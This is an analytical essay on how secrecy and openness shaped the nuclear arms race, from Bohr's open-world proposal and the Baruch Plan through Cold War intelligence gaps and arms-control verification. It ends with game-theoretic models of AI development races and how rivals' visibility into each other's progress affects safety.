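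Franck's committee opposed a surprise attack on Japan because it would damage the trust that an agreement needed. They added that if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay it to gain a larger head start. So they valued secrecy even though they were sure it would not last. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Stimson and his advisers, including Oppenheimer, found the committee's recommendations unpersuasive.

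Oppenheimer grew more critical of secrecy as the arms race went on. In a 1953 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he called for candour towards the American public, who could not judge a policy based on weapons whose numbers and effects the government would not discuss. He wanted openness about progress, which did not require disclosing designs.

Edward Teller also criticized secrecy, but he was the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb and did not want to slow the United States down. He believed that secrecy held back American researchers more than Soviet ones. He liked to compare computing, a fairly open field in which America kept its lead, with nuclear weapons, a secret field in which the Soviet Union caught up. The comparison is weak because American computing also had the support of a huge commercial market. In 1970 he sat on a Defense Science Board panel that thought the United States might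 gain more than it lost from complete openness, even if no other country reciprocated, but did not consider this practical at the time.

Bohr and Teller could therefore recommend similar disclosures even though Bohr hoped that openness would remove the reason to race and Teller hoped that it would help America win.

### The case for keeping the secret

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, told the government in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He underestimated how much uranium the Soviets could find. Their teams collected about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in occupied Germany that year, and more came from mines in eastern Europe. Franck's committee had partly foreseen this. But someone could reject Groves's estimate and still think Bohr was wrong.

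An openness agreement would have bound the two sides very unequally. If the American government had cheated, journalists, members of Congress or disaffected scientists might well have exposed it. The Soviet government controlled the press, foreign travel and its scientists' lives, so it could have admitted inspectors to a few showpiece laboratories and built its bomb somewhere else, while reading everything the Americans published. Stimson came close to this view at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, when he advised Truman that no control organisation could function if it had to rely on a state that ruled through secret police. If he was right, spillover would have run from America to the Soviet Union, and the Americans would have gained little visibility into Soviet work.

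The Soviet leadership had also made up its mind. It already had a uranium project and spies inside the American one. At Potsdam, Truman casually mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, and Stalin replied that he hoped it would be used well against Japan. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government put the Soviet project under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, who had long headed the secret police. The historian David Holloway concludes that Stalin himself makes a different postwar course hard to imagine. Oppenheimer admired Bohr's plan but conceded that nothing he knew about Stalin gave "any shred of hope".

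The Soviet Union began its all-out effort only after the Americans had used the bomb and told their ally almost nothing, which a defender of Bohr can cite in support of openness. But the Soviets were already stealing the plans in 1944, so frankness from Roosevelt was unlikely to make them give up on a bomb.

Secrecy also delayed the Soviet bomb, though by less than Groves hoped. Tighter security would have delayed it a little longer, if Holloway is right about how much the spies helped, and publishing the designs in 1945 would presumably have removed much of the delay. In April 1945, Groves argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that a continued American lead would make the country safer and peace more likely. The United States kept its monopoly through the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, but how far this restrained Stalin is disputed. It did not make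 his diplomats as pliable as James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, had hoped. According to the Department of Energy, the monopoly did not impress the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, when he met Byrnes in the autumn of 1945.

### Physics in the open, bombs in the safe

Most people on both sides of this argument distinguished between nuclear physics and the design and manufacture of bombs. Even Bush and Conant, in their memorandum to Stimson, proposed disclosing nearly everything except the manufacturing and military details after a first demonstration. Robert Patterson, standing in for Stimson, made the same distinction in September 1945. His *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported an approach to the Soviet Union but not telling it how to make bombs. In November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share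 basic science with any country that would do the same, but refused to share practical applications until there were enforceable safeguards.

The distinction makes sense in terms of what a rival would gain. Soviet physicists already understood fission by 1945, so another paper on it would have helped them little. They had much more to learn about purifying uranium, running large reactors and compressing plutonium.

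The American government had already tried to put the distinction into practice. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, now known as the Smyth Report. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, writes that it played "a very delicate game" with openness and secrecy. Citizens needed some information to debate the new weapon, and project scientists needed to know what they were allowed to discuss. Smyth therefore wrote at length about physics and much less about chemistry, metallurgy and the bomb's mechanism. His editors could pass a fact if competent scientists already knew it or could work it out, or if fifteen people in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year. The test was sensible because it measured how much time a rival would save.

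Smyth's report still revealed some useful information. It described several ways of producing the explosive materials and showed that the Americans had made them work on an industrial scale, which could spare another country some expensive failures. Soviet publishers soon brought out a translation in a large edition. According to the blog Restricted Data, the American analyst Arnold Kramish examined the translation and found signs of very close reading. The later American edition omitted a remark about fission products that had nearly stopped the big reactors at Hanford from running, but the Russian text included it. Someone had evidently compared the two American versions, and the cut had only marked the passage as important.

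Congress restricted information much more tightly in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also known as the McMahon Act. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered information on making atomic weapons, producing their explosive materials and using those materials for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone produced it and stayed secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. The House of Representatives raised the maximum penalty for misusing it to death or life imprisonment and required the FBI to investigate every employee with access, according to Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013).

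The Act instructed the commission to encourage the free interchange of scientific ideas. But it also replaced scientists' default of openness with one of secrecy, so officials now had to justify releasing information. The law even cut off information to Britain, whose physicists had helped to build the bomb.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

While Congress debated the Act, the United States offered to give up atomic secrecy altogether. In January 1946 the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control, and Acheson recruited a panel of consultants that was led by David Lilienthal and included Oppenheimer. They wrote the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

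The panel did not think inspection alone would be enough. If countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to prove that some material was going into weapons, even though the same plants could serve peaceful or military purposes. The panel proposed that an international authority own and operate all the dangerous facilities. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to judge intentions. The plan offered states a way to trust a control system with somewhat less openness between them than Bohr thought necessary. The panel also expected atomic secrets to disappear once the authority was fully operating. The United States would disclose theory first and practical knowledge in stages, and could keep its bombs during the early stages.

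According to Oppenheimer, Bohr was unhappy with the report because the panel had not put the abolition of secrets at its centre. Even so, American military advisers at the United Nations observed that the proposal would leave no military secrets.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as his representative, presented a modified version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His version added swift punishment for violators, which no country would be able to veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, with arrangements for control to come later. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's approach, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and the talks ended without agreement.

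The veto was probably not decisive, though it attracted the most attention. Acheson thought Baruch's threat of punishment only gave the Soviet Union another reason to reject a treaty. The two sides disagreed more about which steps should come first. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the control system was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own project while the United States stayed armed. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States first and left it to trust a closed country. A ban on national plants also had little appeal for Stalin, who was building some and whose spies had already supplied much of the knowledge the Americans were offering.

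Bohr could reply that this was the kind of late offer he had warned against. The United States had already destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, and it tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. Stimson had also seen the problem by September 1945, when he reversed his advice from Potsdam in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) and urged a direct approach to Moscow before distrust hardened. But if bad timing can excuse any refusal, no failed negotiation could count as evidence against Bohr's theory.

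### What the Soviet test settled

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. This is strong evidence for Bohr's claim that the monopoly would be short. Bush, Conant and the Franck committee had been roughly right about the timing. Groves had been wrong by sixteen years, and espionage accounts for only a few of them.

The first Soviet nuclear test only partly supports the claim about secrecy and fear. It surprised Washington. Three weeks later, before Truman announced it, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed. The surprise clearly helped the advocates of that programme, though they might have won even if everyone had expected the Soviet bomb.

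The Soviet side fits Bohr's account less well. Stalin's spies gave him an unusually good view of the American project, and he built a bomb anyway. He was reacting to a weapon he knew existed, and more visibility would not have made it less alarming. At most, Bohr's supporters can say that stolen knowledge, unlike a voluntary offer, does not show that the other side means well.

The test provides almost no evidence about inspection or the open world, since neither country had opened its plants to the other. Bohr published his letter to the United Nations on 9 June 1950, and the Korean War broke out sixteen days later. That year he refused when campaigners asked him to support the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to ban atomic weapons. Aaserud reports that Bohr insisted any approach had to begin with a full exchange of information.

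Bohr's claim that the United States would lose little by making an early offer is also untested, because nobody made the offer. But historians now know that by 1944 Stalin had already learned through espionage that the Americans were building a bomb, so Roosevelt would have given away very little by telling him.

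## What did secrecy and openness do during the Cold War?

After 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other was building nuclear weapons, but often not how many. American analysts twice greatly overestimated Soviet forces, and both times they used photographs to correct their estimates. Satellites later let the two governments count enough of each other's weapons to agree on limits. Openness about forces therefore has a fairly good record, although it frightened the weaker side at least once. Openness about methods is harder to judge. The nuclear knowledge that governments released in 1955 helped India towards its 1974 nuclear test, but so did a reactor from Canada.

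### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s Americans had to estimate Soviet bomber numbers from brief sightings. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviet air force seems to have flown the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations at its 1955 Aviation Day display. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since some of any fleet is always out of service, they assumed that as many as 40 might exist. US Air Force experts then projected a heavy-bomber force of 800 by 1961. That figure had fallen to about 200 by 1957, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. By mid-1960 American intelligence put the actual force at 135, including tankers.

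The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, began crossing the Soviet Union in July 1956. Its first missions photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them. Howard Stoertz, who joined the CIA's estimates staff in 1956, recalls in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the expected bombers did not turn up in Soviet air force units or seem to be leaving the factories. The White House could now refuse the US Air Force's requests for extra B-52s. But it could not tell the public why, because the flights were secret, and the argument in Congress continued.

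The Soviet Union led Americans to believe in a bomber gap by putting on a display, and the Americans disproved the gap with photographs that the Soviet Union would have prevented if it could. A government that distrusts its rival has good reason to give more weight to evidence the rival would have kept hidden than to evidence the rival chose to show.

The missile gap followed in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellites. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* contains the August 1960 estimate, in which analysts could not positively identify a single operational launch site and admitted that they had "insufficient direct evidence" of the programme's scale. They therefore reasoned partly from what Soviet leaders would want. Air Force intelligence believed that the Soviets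 sought military superiority and gave the highest forecast. Army intelligence thought the failure to find launch sites was itself important evidence, and joined the Navy in giving the lowest.

Corona, the first American photographic satellite, returned its first pictures that same month. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their figures drastically, according to the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The table compares the reduced figures with the forecasts of 1960, including those for mid-1961 in the internal memorandum *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

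| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961, as forecast in 1960 | 1961, as estimated that September | Mid-1963, as forecast in 1960 | Mid-1963, as forecast in September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 150 | 10–25 | 400 | 75–125 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 10–25 | 200 | 75–125 |
| Air Force | 200 | about 50 | 700 | about 250 |

Historians now think the true number in 1961 was below ten. The CIA (1975) attributes the correction to spies and intercepted communications as well as satellites.

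Ignorance led to overestimates more often than underestimates. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on some of these estimates, writes in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that analysts hedged towards the most plausible worst case because an underestimate could lead to defeat. If analysts generally do this, a secretive country should expect its rival to overestimate its capabilities.

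The false missile gap probably made the arms race worse. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, and as president he sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes in early 1961. The new estimates did not reverse the build-up, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Once a programme has contractors and supporters in Congress, better information about the enemy may come too late to stop it.

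The truth about the missile balance was much less reassuring to Moscow. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that the United States was well ahead and knew it. Khrushchev had claimed missiles he did not have in order to look strong, and within a year of the speech he was sending missiles to Cuba. Historians count the exposure of Soviet weakness among his motives, along with his wish to defend Cuba from invasion.

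The photographs had also shown the Americans the locations of Soviet launch sites, which were few and unprotected. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined how a small bomber attack might destroy most of the Soviet long-range force on the ground. Kennedy never ordered such an attack. Still, the photographs improved Washington's chances of a successful first strike even as they reduced its reason to build more weapons, so they may have improved arms-race stability while damaging crisis stability.

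### How satellites made the 1972 agreements possible

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range bombers and missiles on both sides, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept them either. In 1972 the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) agreements without any inspectors. One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted missile defences, and the other, an interim agreement, froze the number of missile launchers.

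By then each side could check the other by satellite. The agreement limited launchers because satellites could reliably count silos and submarines, but not missiles stored elsewhere. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its weapons from them. Both had accepted permanent surveillance by their rival, as long as they didn't have to admit foreign inspectors.

Cameras could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The interim agreement did not limit that number, partly because neither government wanted to give up multiple warheads, and both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s. Even so, the buildup shows how a race can shift to capabilities that a rival can't count.

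Other things besides satellites had changed since 1964. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, but by 1972 it had more ICBM launchers than the United States. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that the Nixon administration used the ABM Treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time. Satellites were probably necessary for the 1972 agreements, but the comparison with 1964 can't show that they were sufficient.

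### The danger of being inspected

Weapons that satellites can't count require inspectors, who may see more than the weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turn this into a formal model. One state considers secretly building a banned weapon, and the other watches. If the first state is to keep the agreement, cheating must cost it at least as much as it expects to gain:

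δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates for the two states together, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the cheating state's gain from getting the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. The effort costs k, and δ discounts future payoffs.

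Suppose that λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, and that δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The agreement then holds if τ is at least 0.22. If the weapon is twice as valuable, so that G is 80, the watching state must monitor more closely, with a τ of at least 0.67.

But closer monitoring may reveal where the inspected state is weak. Above some level of openness, the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose this happens once τ passes 0.5. The two states in the first example can then settle on any level between 0.22 and 0.5, but in the second example no level satisfies both, and they race. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. They reason that a state caught at once by perfect monitoring would gain nothing it could not have had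 without an agreement. This would be less reassuring to a country that had let its own programme run down while the agreement held.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of land-based missiles, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to escape the problem. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily lose track of. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States and, as officials joked, could turn up even at the factory that made Froot Loops cereal.

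The main difficulty was a Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. To tell the missiles apart, American engineers designed a factory-exit scanner that measured the second stage through the closed canister. The scanner could identify a banned missile while revealing little else.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what inspectors would find. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, warned the Politburo in 1986 that inspections would expose the disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leadership decided that this would embarrass the army more than endanger the country. Coe and Vaynman say the episode supports their theory because agreement followed once both sides judged the risk mild. But Mikhail Gorbachev badly wanted to reduce military spending, and leaders who want an agreement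 may judge its risks milder for that reason. Vaynman herself argues in a later book that leadership changes can persuade states to take a calculated risk on intensive verification even when they expect deception.

Iraq showed after the Cold War what can happen when inspections continue to pose a severe security risk. It had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

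### Velikhov's invitations

Between 1986 and 1989 the Soviet Union opened several secret sites to Americans before any treaty required it to. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and Gorbachev's leading technical adviser on nuclear arms control, arranged the visits. The American physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in most of them, lists five in an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), a meeting in Copenhagen on Bohr's letter to the United Nations.

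The first experiment let American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan. Western governments had long argued about whether seismometers could tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and Soviet governments had resisted foreign instruments on their soil. Von Hippel credits the experiment with restarting the negotiations that led to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. But the treaty came ten years later, after the Soviet Union had ended, so the experiment can only have been one of several causes.

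In 1983 American satellites found an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet government claimed that it was for tracking spacecraft. American scientists, members of Congress and journalists inspected the radar in 1987. The Americans already knew about the violation, but the visit gave them a closer look at what had been built and made the Soviet explanation harder to maintain. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

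Another visit disproved the US Defense Department's claim that a laser at the Sary Shagan test range could destroy satellites. The other two visits took Americans to a closed plutonium reactor in the Urals and to a Soviet warship in the Black Sea, where both sides tested ways of detecting the radiation from a real warhead.

Von Hippel concludes that Bohr was right that disarmament requires the trust openness creates. The visits are the best cases for Bohr's view, because the Soviet government offered access instead of just tolerating satellites. But it did so when it already wanted to end the arms race, and von Hippel is judging a programme he helped to run. The visits are good evidence that openness can make a sincere change of policy believable, but they are little help in judging whether openness could have produced such a change in Stalin's time.

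### When states reveal what they can do

A weapon can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but revealing too much about it may help the rival find a defence. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when another could do the same job if the rival countered it, and when the rival may be unable to counter it. Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. Governments on both sides had to reconsider what to disclose about this effort as submarines and sensors improved.

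Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a navy can show that it can hit ships at a certain range without revealing how the missile works. The equivalent in AI research would be to disclose progress but not methods. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* studies how the United States chose what to reveal about the B-2 bomber and other weapons, and when.

If states disclose for advantage, their rivals should read the disclosures with that motive in mind. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck, while better American ships looked weak because they kept theirs out of sight. A country judging the naval balance by appearances would have got it wrong, much as the Americans were misled on Aviation Day.

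### From Geneva to India's test

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The next year Congress loosened the secrecy rules in the 1946 Atomic Energy Act. In August 1955 Homi Bhabha, the founder of India's nuclear programme, presided over a meeting in Geneva of scientists from more than 70 countries. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union released a large amount of information about reactors. When American and Soviet physicists compared nuclear data they had measured separately in secret, the values agreed closely, so secrecy had mostly made each side repeat the other's work.

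Governments also published methods of reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. In the American Purex method, engineers dissolve the fuel in nitric acid and use an organic solvent to extract the uranium and plutonium. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a leading French nuclear chemist, later recalled that France had decided on its own to publish its extraction technique. As in 1939, France's decision to publish gave other countries less reason to keep their own work secret.

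Reprocessing allows a country to reuse plutonium as reactor fuel, but it also supplies the material for a bomb. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general problem that states want to restrict costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. In 1955 most governments expected nuclear power to need plutonium eventually, so withholding reprocessing would have seemed to them like withholding a technology they would need to generate electricity.

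India soon used both kinds of knowledge. Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes but accepted no international inspections. The reactor started up in 1960, and by the mid-1960s India had a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, that used the Purex method. On 18 May 1974 India set off a device made with plutonium from CIRUS underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

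People still disagree about how much Atoms for Peace was to blame. Leonard Weiss, an architect of the American non-proliferation law of 1978, argued in 2003 that the programme had accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons. Besides releasing papers, it let more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers work at American nuclear facilities. Its defenders reply that the technology would have spread anyway, and that Atoms for Peace also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian plants are not supplying weapons. Their first argument is plausible, since the Soviet Union, Britain and France all had nuclear programmes by 1955 and could have helped India instead.

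The published reprocessing chemistry probably saved India some years, because its engineers could start with a process that worked. They would have found it much harder to get the plutonium without a reactor. The published chemistry also did not determine the date of the test, which came about ten years after the Trombay plant opened. During those years China tested its first bomb, India's leaders disagreed over whether to respond, and Indian physicists had to work out a bomb design because nobody had published one in Geneva.

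India's case is poor evidence about the effect of publication alone, because India received papers, training and equipment together. It also differs from a race between a leader and a laggard. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other no advantage by publishing reactor designs that both already had, but they helped a third country outside their race. After India's nuclear test, the main exporting countries tightened their rules on selling reactors, reprocessing equipment and nuclear materials, but did not try to recall the papers.

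### Keeping basic research open

By the early 1980s American officials were worried that the Soviet military was benefiting from Western science. In August 1982 the Defense Department had about a hundred papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego shortly before it began. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences, led by Dale Corson, reported soon afterwards that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but very little of it through open scientific communication and much more through espionage and purchases. The panel thought the United States would be safer if its researchers kept making rapid progress than if it tried to restrict access to their work.

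President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which he signed in September 1985. The directive set a policy of keeping the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to industrial design and production. The government must classify any federally funded research of this kind that it needs to control, and it may not restrict what it leaves unclassified unless a law requires it. George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

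The directive is evidence of what a government thought worth protecting during an arms race, but nobody measured what would have happened under tighter rules. The Corson panel also would have allowed limited controls in fields where the technology was developing rapidly, basic science quickly led to applications, the Soviet Union would soon benefit militarily, and the information was not available elsewhere. The first two conditions describe AI research today very well. The last is harder to meet, since several countries now do such research.

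The Atomic Energy Act offers the opposite model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider it a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, though they expect American courts to presume such a scheme unconstitutional unless the government could prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine. India's experience suggests that the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium did more. Mark and Scher compare advanced computer chips to these materials, and algorithms to nuclear science. If the comparison holds, restricting chips would delay a rival longer than classifying papers would.

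## What do models of races say about rivals seeing each other's progress?

Formal models of races for dangerous technology reach different conclusions about whether rivals should see each other's progress. In some, a team that learns how close its rival is cuts back on safety to win. In others, a firm slows down only if it can see its rival slowing down too. Most of the difference comes from what the rivals can see and whether they can react to it before the race ends. The disaster in these models is an accident caused by haste. None of them includes the possibility that a team that is behind attacks the leader out of fear, so they can't show whether visibility makes a first strike more likely.

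### A race with one decision

Most later models start from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

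A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate how much safety the winner keeps under three information conditions. The last two columns give the results of their formulas for two teams.

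| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Average risk of disaster if e = 1 and µ = 2 | Average risk of disaster if e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | µ / (en) | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's capability, with a gap of Δ between the top two | Δ / e | 42% | 67% |

The formula in the last row follows from the laggard's incentive to overtake. Suppose Alder, the leading project in the earlier example, is ahead of Birch by Δ and chooses safety level s. Birch can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to Birch, while letting Alder win is worth (1 − e)s. Birch has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. Alder chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition.

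Now let e = 1 and µ = 2, and give Alder a capability of 1.6. If neither project knows the other's capability, Alder chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20 per cent risk of disaster, whatever Birch's capability. If Birch's capability is 1.4 and both projects know it, Alder leads by only 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 per cent. If Birch's capability is 0.4 and both know it, Alder can choose complete safety, and the risk falls to zero.

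With these values, visibility helps when Birch is less than half as capable as Alder and hurts when it is closer. The two cases are equally likely, but the harm is larger on average than the benefit. This is because each reduction in Alder's lead below 1 lowers its safety by the same amount, while any lead beyond 1 adds no safety, since Alder is already completely safe.

The result can reverse when rivals are less hostile. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, teams that see each other's progress run a lower average risk than teams that know only their own capability. A team that knows it is behind a tolerable rival would rather let the rival win safely than cut corners to catch up. If it doesn't know it is behind, it keeps cutting corners in case it can still win.

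The safest condition, in which teams don't know even their own capability, would be nearly impossible to arrange. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now test their own models constantly, so the useful comparison is between the other two conditions.

Rivals could also agree to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profit. This makes losing less bad, which lowers the effective enmity. Suppose e is 1, each firm pledges half its winnings, and firms regard the money going to good causes as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then drops to 0.625, and with µ = 2 the average risk between two firms that see each other's progress falls from 42 to 28 per cent. The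 pledge could be hard to enforce, because the winner might by then be too powerful to sue.

### What luck changes

In that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Writing k for a project's capability minus its safety level, they give Alder this chance of beating Birch:

exp(m × k of Alder) / [exp(m × k of Alder) + exp(m × k of Birch)]

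The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly an advantage affects who wins. At m = 0 the outcome is a coin toss. At m = 6, an advantage of 0.1 gives Alder a 65 per cent chance of winning, and an advantage of 0.5 gives it 95 per cent. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that seeing each other's progress makes rivals compete less if they are far apart, but sacrifice safety to win if they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (m). In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, visibility lowers the risk when m is below 6 and raises it when m is above 6. Luck makes close rivals in particular less willing to sacrifice safety, because they gain less from doing so when a small advantage no longer settles the race.

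The extra danger above m = 6 can be slight. At these settings, the 2013 formulas, which describe the limit of a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49 per cent whether or not the rivals can see each other's progress. The difference is larger when capabilities are more spread out, as in the example with µ = 2.

If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, the same disclosure could be safe early in a race and dangerous near its end. They argue that decisiveness rises as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell what extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well how long the remaining work would take. AI's place on this scale is unclear. Developers can often predict how much better a model will get with more computing power, which suggests high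 decisiveness, but nobody knows how much better it must get to give its owner a lasting advantage.

They also give a historical example for each combination of a small or large gap between rivals and hidden or visible capabilities. Sputnik showed the Americans that they had a close rival and set off a space race. The supposed missile gap made the Americans think they were far behind, so they built missiles quickly. South Africa hid its nuclear programme, and no neighbour raced against it.

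These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. South Africa had no neighbour close to a bomb, so it might have avoided a race even if it had announced its programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an honest Soviet count of missiles might have prevented the American build-up, but Kennedy's programme continued even after the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had very few.

In their model, the race becomes more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance because both sides run risky tests. Each side then takes less care because it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Publishing a method lets more projects copy it, so more of them can test it carelessly.

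### Seeing a rival stop

In both of these models each side chooses its safety level once, whereas real projects can slow down, watch their rivals and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance at the same speed until one decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone, but they keep earning money from what they have built.

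Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither will go past the point at which a firm would stop if it believed its rival had already frozen its technology. A firm that stops there can count on its rival to see this and stop too.

That point may still come much later than the one the firms would choose together. Suppose that each year of development raises a firm's own profits by 12 per cent and lowers its rival's by 8 per cent, and that the yearly risk of disaster starts at zero and grows by 2 percentage points with each year of development. Together the firms would do best to stop after two years, when the risk reaches 4 per cent and equals the net gain from both of them advancing. But each firm weighs the risk against its own 12 per cent gain, so with perfect visibility they stop only after six years.

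If a firm is slow to detect that its rival has stopped, the outcome can be much worse. A firm that stops may face years of danger from a rival that hasn't noticed, so it gains little by stopping. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan, and disaster is certain to happen eventually. When detection is fast enough, the firms always stop eventually, and under a technical condition on profits they overshoot by an amount roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

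Faster detection also makes it more tempting for each firm to wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If confirmation takes a year, waiting means a year of extra risk, and a firm that mostly trusts its rival may prefer to stop at once. If it takes a month, waiting adds little risk, but neither firm will stop if both wait for the other.

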